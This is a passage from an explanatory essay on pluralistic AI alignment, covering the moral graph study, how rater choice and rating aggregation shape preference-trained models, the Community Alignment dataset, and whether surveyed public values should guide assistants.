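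In the study, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how an assistant should respond. If someone gave a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan protected, or when the person had lived by it. Each interview produced a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to when deciding how to respond. One person's card on honesty might list the limits of the evidence, and another's might list ways the listener could misunderstand.

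The researchers merged similar cards, which left 85 values. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and instead tries to awaken the child's curiosity. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If most participants who read a story thought so, the researchers added a link between the two values for that kind of situation. They called the resulting network of 100 links a moral graph.

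The values were ranked with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages for search engines. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and understanding the child wiser than curiosity. Both judgments then raise the score of understanding the child, even though nobody compared it with discipline.

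Klingefjord and colleagues didn't train a model on the graph. They showed how a prompted GPT-4 might use the graph's values in a conversation, and otherwise tested the process by asking participants about it. About 89% felt it represented them well, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Participants also rated the process more highly than separate groups rated two Polis discussions. However, *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report, acknowledges that participants had never used a model trained on the graph and would probably be less satisfied once it had real consequences.

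The researchers also tested whether expertise raises a value's rank in the graph. The most common value among participants who had considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, its PageRank ranking rose, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This result covers only one value, which appeared in 22% of 60 interviews, or about 13 people.

The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and readers may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Showing readers equally persuasive stories for the reverse changes would help reveal how much their own views mattered. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and suggest using real people's stories instead. The sample is also small, with about 1,500 judgments for 100 links, or an average of at most about 15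 per link.

The Meaning Alignment Institute later released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a model that marks the values behind parts of its responses. It was trained on conversations written by a language model. Its documentation doesn't mention the 500 participants or their graph, so the model isn't evidence that training on the graph works.

### How raters and aggregation change a model

Developers also combine people's values when they train on ratings of a model's responses, even if they never write down a rule for combining them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of raters and the method of combining their ratings affect the result. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity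 and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

The researchers applied preference training to seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights and had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' responses, apparently from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on the same number of men's ratings. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'. These differences are small but were consistent across the models.

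The method of combining ratings mattered more. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the methods also differed in how much training data they used. Requiring full agreement leaves about 260 of the 1,761 responses, and this reduction alone may explain the result in the last row. Averaging the ratings and taking the first person's rating both give one rating per response, so the difference between those two methods is better evidence that the other raters' opinions help.

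Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents people more fairly. A model trained on every rating still learns one way of responding, and the test didn't measure whether people in the minority preferred it. The result gives a developer with several clusters a reason to keep all the ratings, but it doesn't determine which cluster should prevail when they conflict.

### Preferences that the data can't reveal

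A model can learn from ratings only about differences between the responses people see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers four secular responses, nobody can express a preference for one that draws on faith.

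A common model of such choices shows why more raters don't help. It gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing $a$ over $b$ depends on the difference between the scores. Let $q$ be a response's general quality, $v$ how spiritual it is, and $w$ how much the person wants spiritual responses. The difference is

$$(q_a - q_b) + w(v_a - v_b).$$

If both responses are equally secular, $v_a - v_b$ is zero and $w$ has no effect on the choice. Religious and secular clusters could then make the same choices, and a developer who trained a model on each would get two nearly identical models.

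To find out how common this is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' responses nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. When a model wrote four responses to a request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional response, and the same was true of responses favouring survival values.

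Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because their responses all lean toward the same values. The researchers instead prompted one model to make the responses in each set differ in values, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. This gave better training data than ordinary samples from all 21 models. They used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so developers can study how people disagree about the same choice.

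Some of the labels are only loosely connected to people's values. For a request about redecorating a living room, the "survival" response recommends practical, durable furniture, which someone might choose just because they have children. Developers who use this method for clusters should check that members of each cluster prefer the responses written for them.

### Should reported values guide an assistant?

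All these methods assume that what people say they value should influence how an assistant behaves. The main argument for this is democratic. Assistants affect how large numbers of people work and communicate, but Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers choose the assistants' values, with little opportunity for anyone else to contribute. Abiri argues that publishing even a thoughtful constitution doesn't solve this, because it makes a company's choices transparent without making the company accountable to the people who live with them. Huang, Liao and colleagues add that people may accept a rule they dislike if the process that produced it was fair.

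A common attitude can still be harmful or uninformed. Many respondents to the World Values Survey think wife-beating is sometimes justifiable, and counting their answers fairly doesn't make it justifiable. People may also lack information relevant to a rule. Participants in OpenAI's study judged one conversation at a time, without considering, for instance, whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Klingefjord and colleagues object that averaging and similar methods select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

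One reply is that surveys could get better answers by asking better questions. *OpenAI x DFT* notes that the World Values Survey asks whether we depend too much on science and too little on faith, but not why people think so, and suggests that their reasons might conflict less than their answers. The moral graph offers some support, since Republicans and Democrats often agreed on which value was wiser. However, that evidence covers only three requests in one country, and GPT-4 wrote the stories used to compare the values.

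The public's constitution also suggests that people don't simply want an assistant to share their attitudes. It included principles supporting balanced information and opposing cruelty, violence and harassment. This is encouraging but only a partial test of the objection, because the researchers had removed hateful statements before the final selection.

Another reply is to let public values decide only within limits, such as basic human rights, just as many democracies restrict what a majority can do. This would exclude the answers on wife-beating but still let clusters differ over how cautious career advice should be. However, somebody has to set the limits, and if the developer does so alone, people can again object that the process is undemocratic. If the developer ignores the public altogether, the assistant follows the developer's values, which may also be mistaken.

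The democratic argument is weaker for survey clusters than for Collective Constitutional AI. Participants in that project knew they were choosing rules for a chatbot. Respondents to the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey answered questions about their own lives, and someone who values tradition may not want a machine to promote it. They had no vote on how a developer would use their answers and have no way to challenge the result. Their answers are good evidence of what different people care about but don't authorise anyone to act on their behalf. To get closer to authorisation, a developer could show members of each cluster the proposed rules, let them object, and publish which objections it rejected and why.
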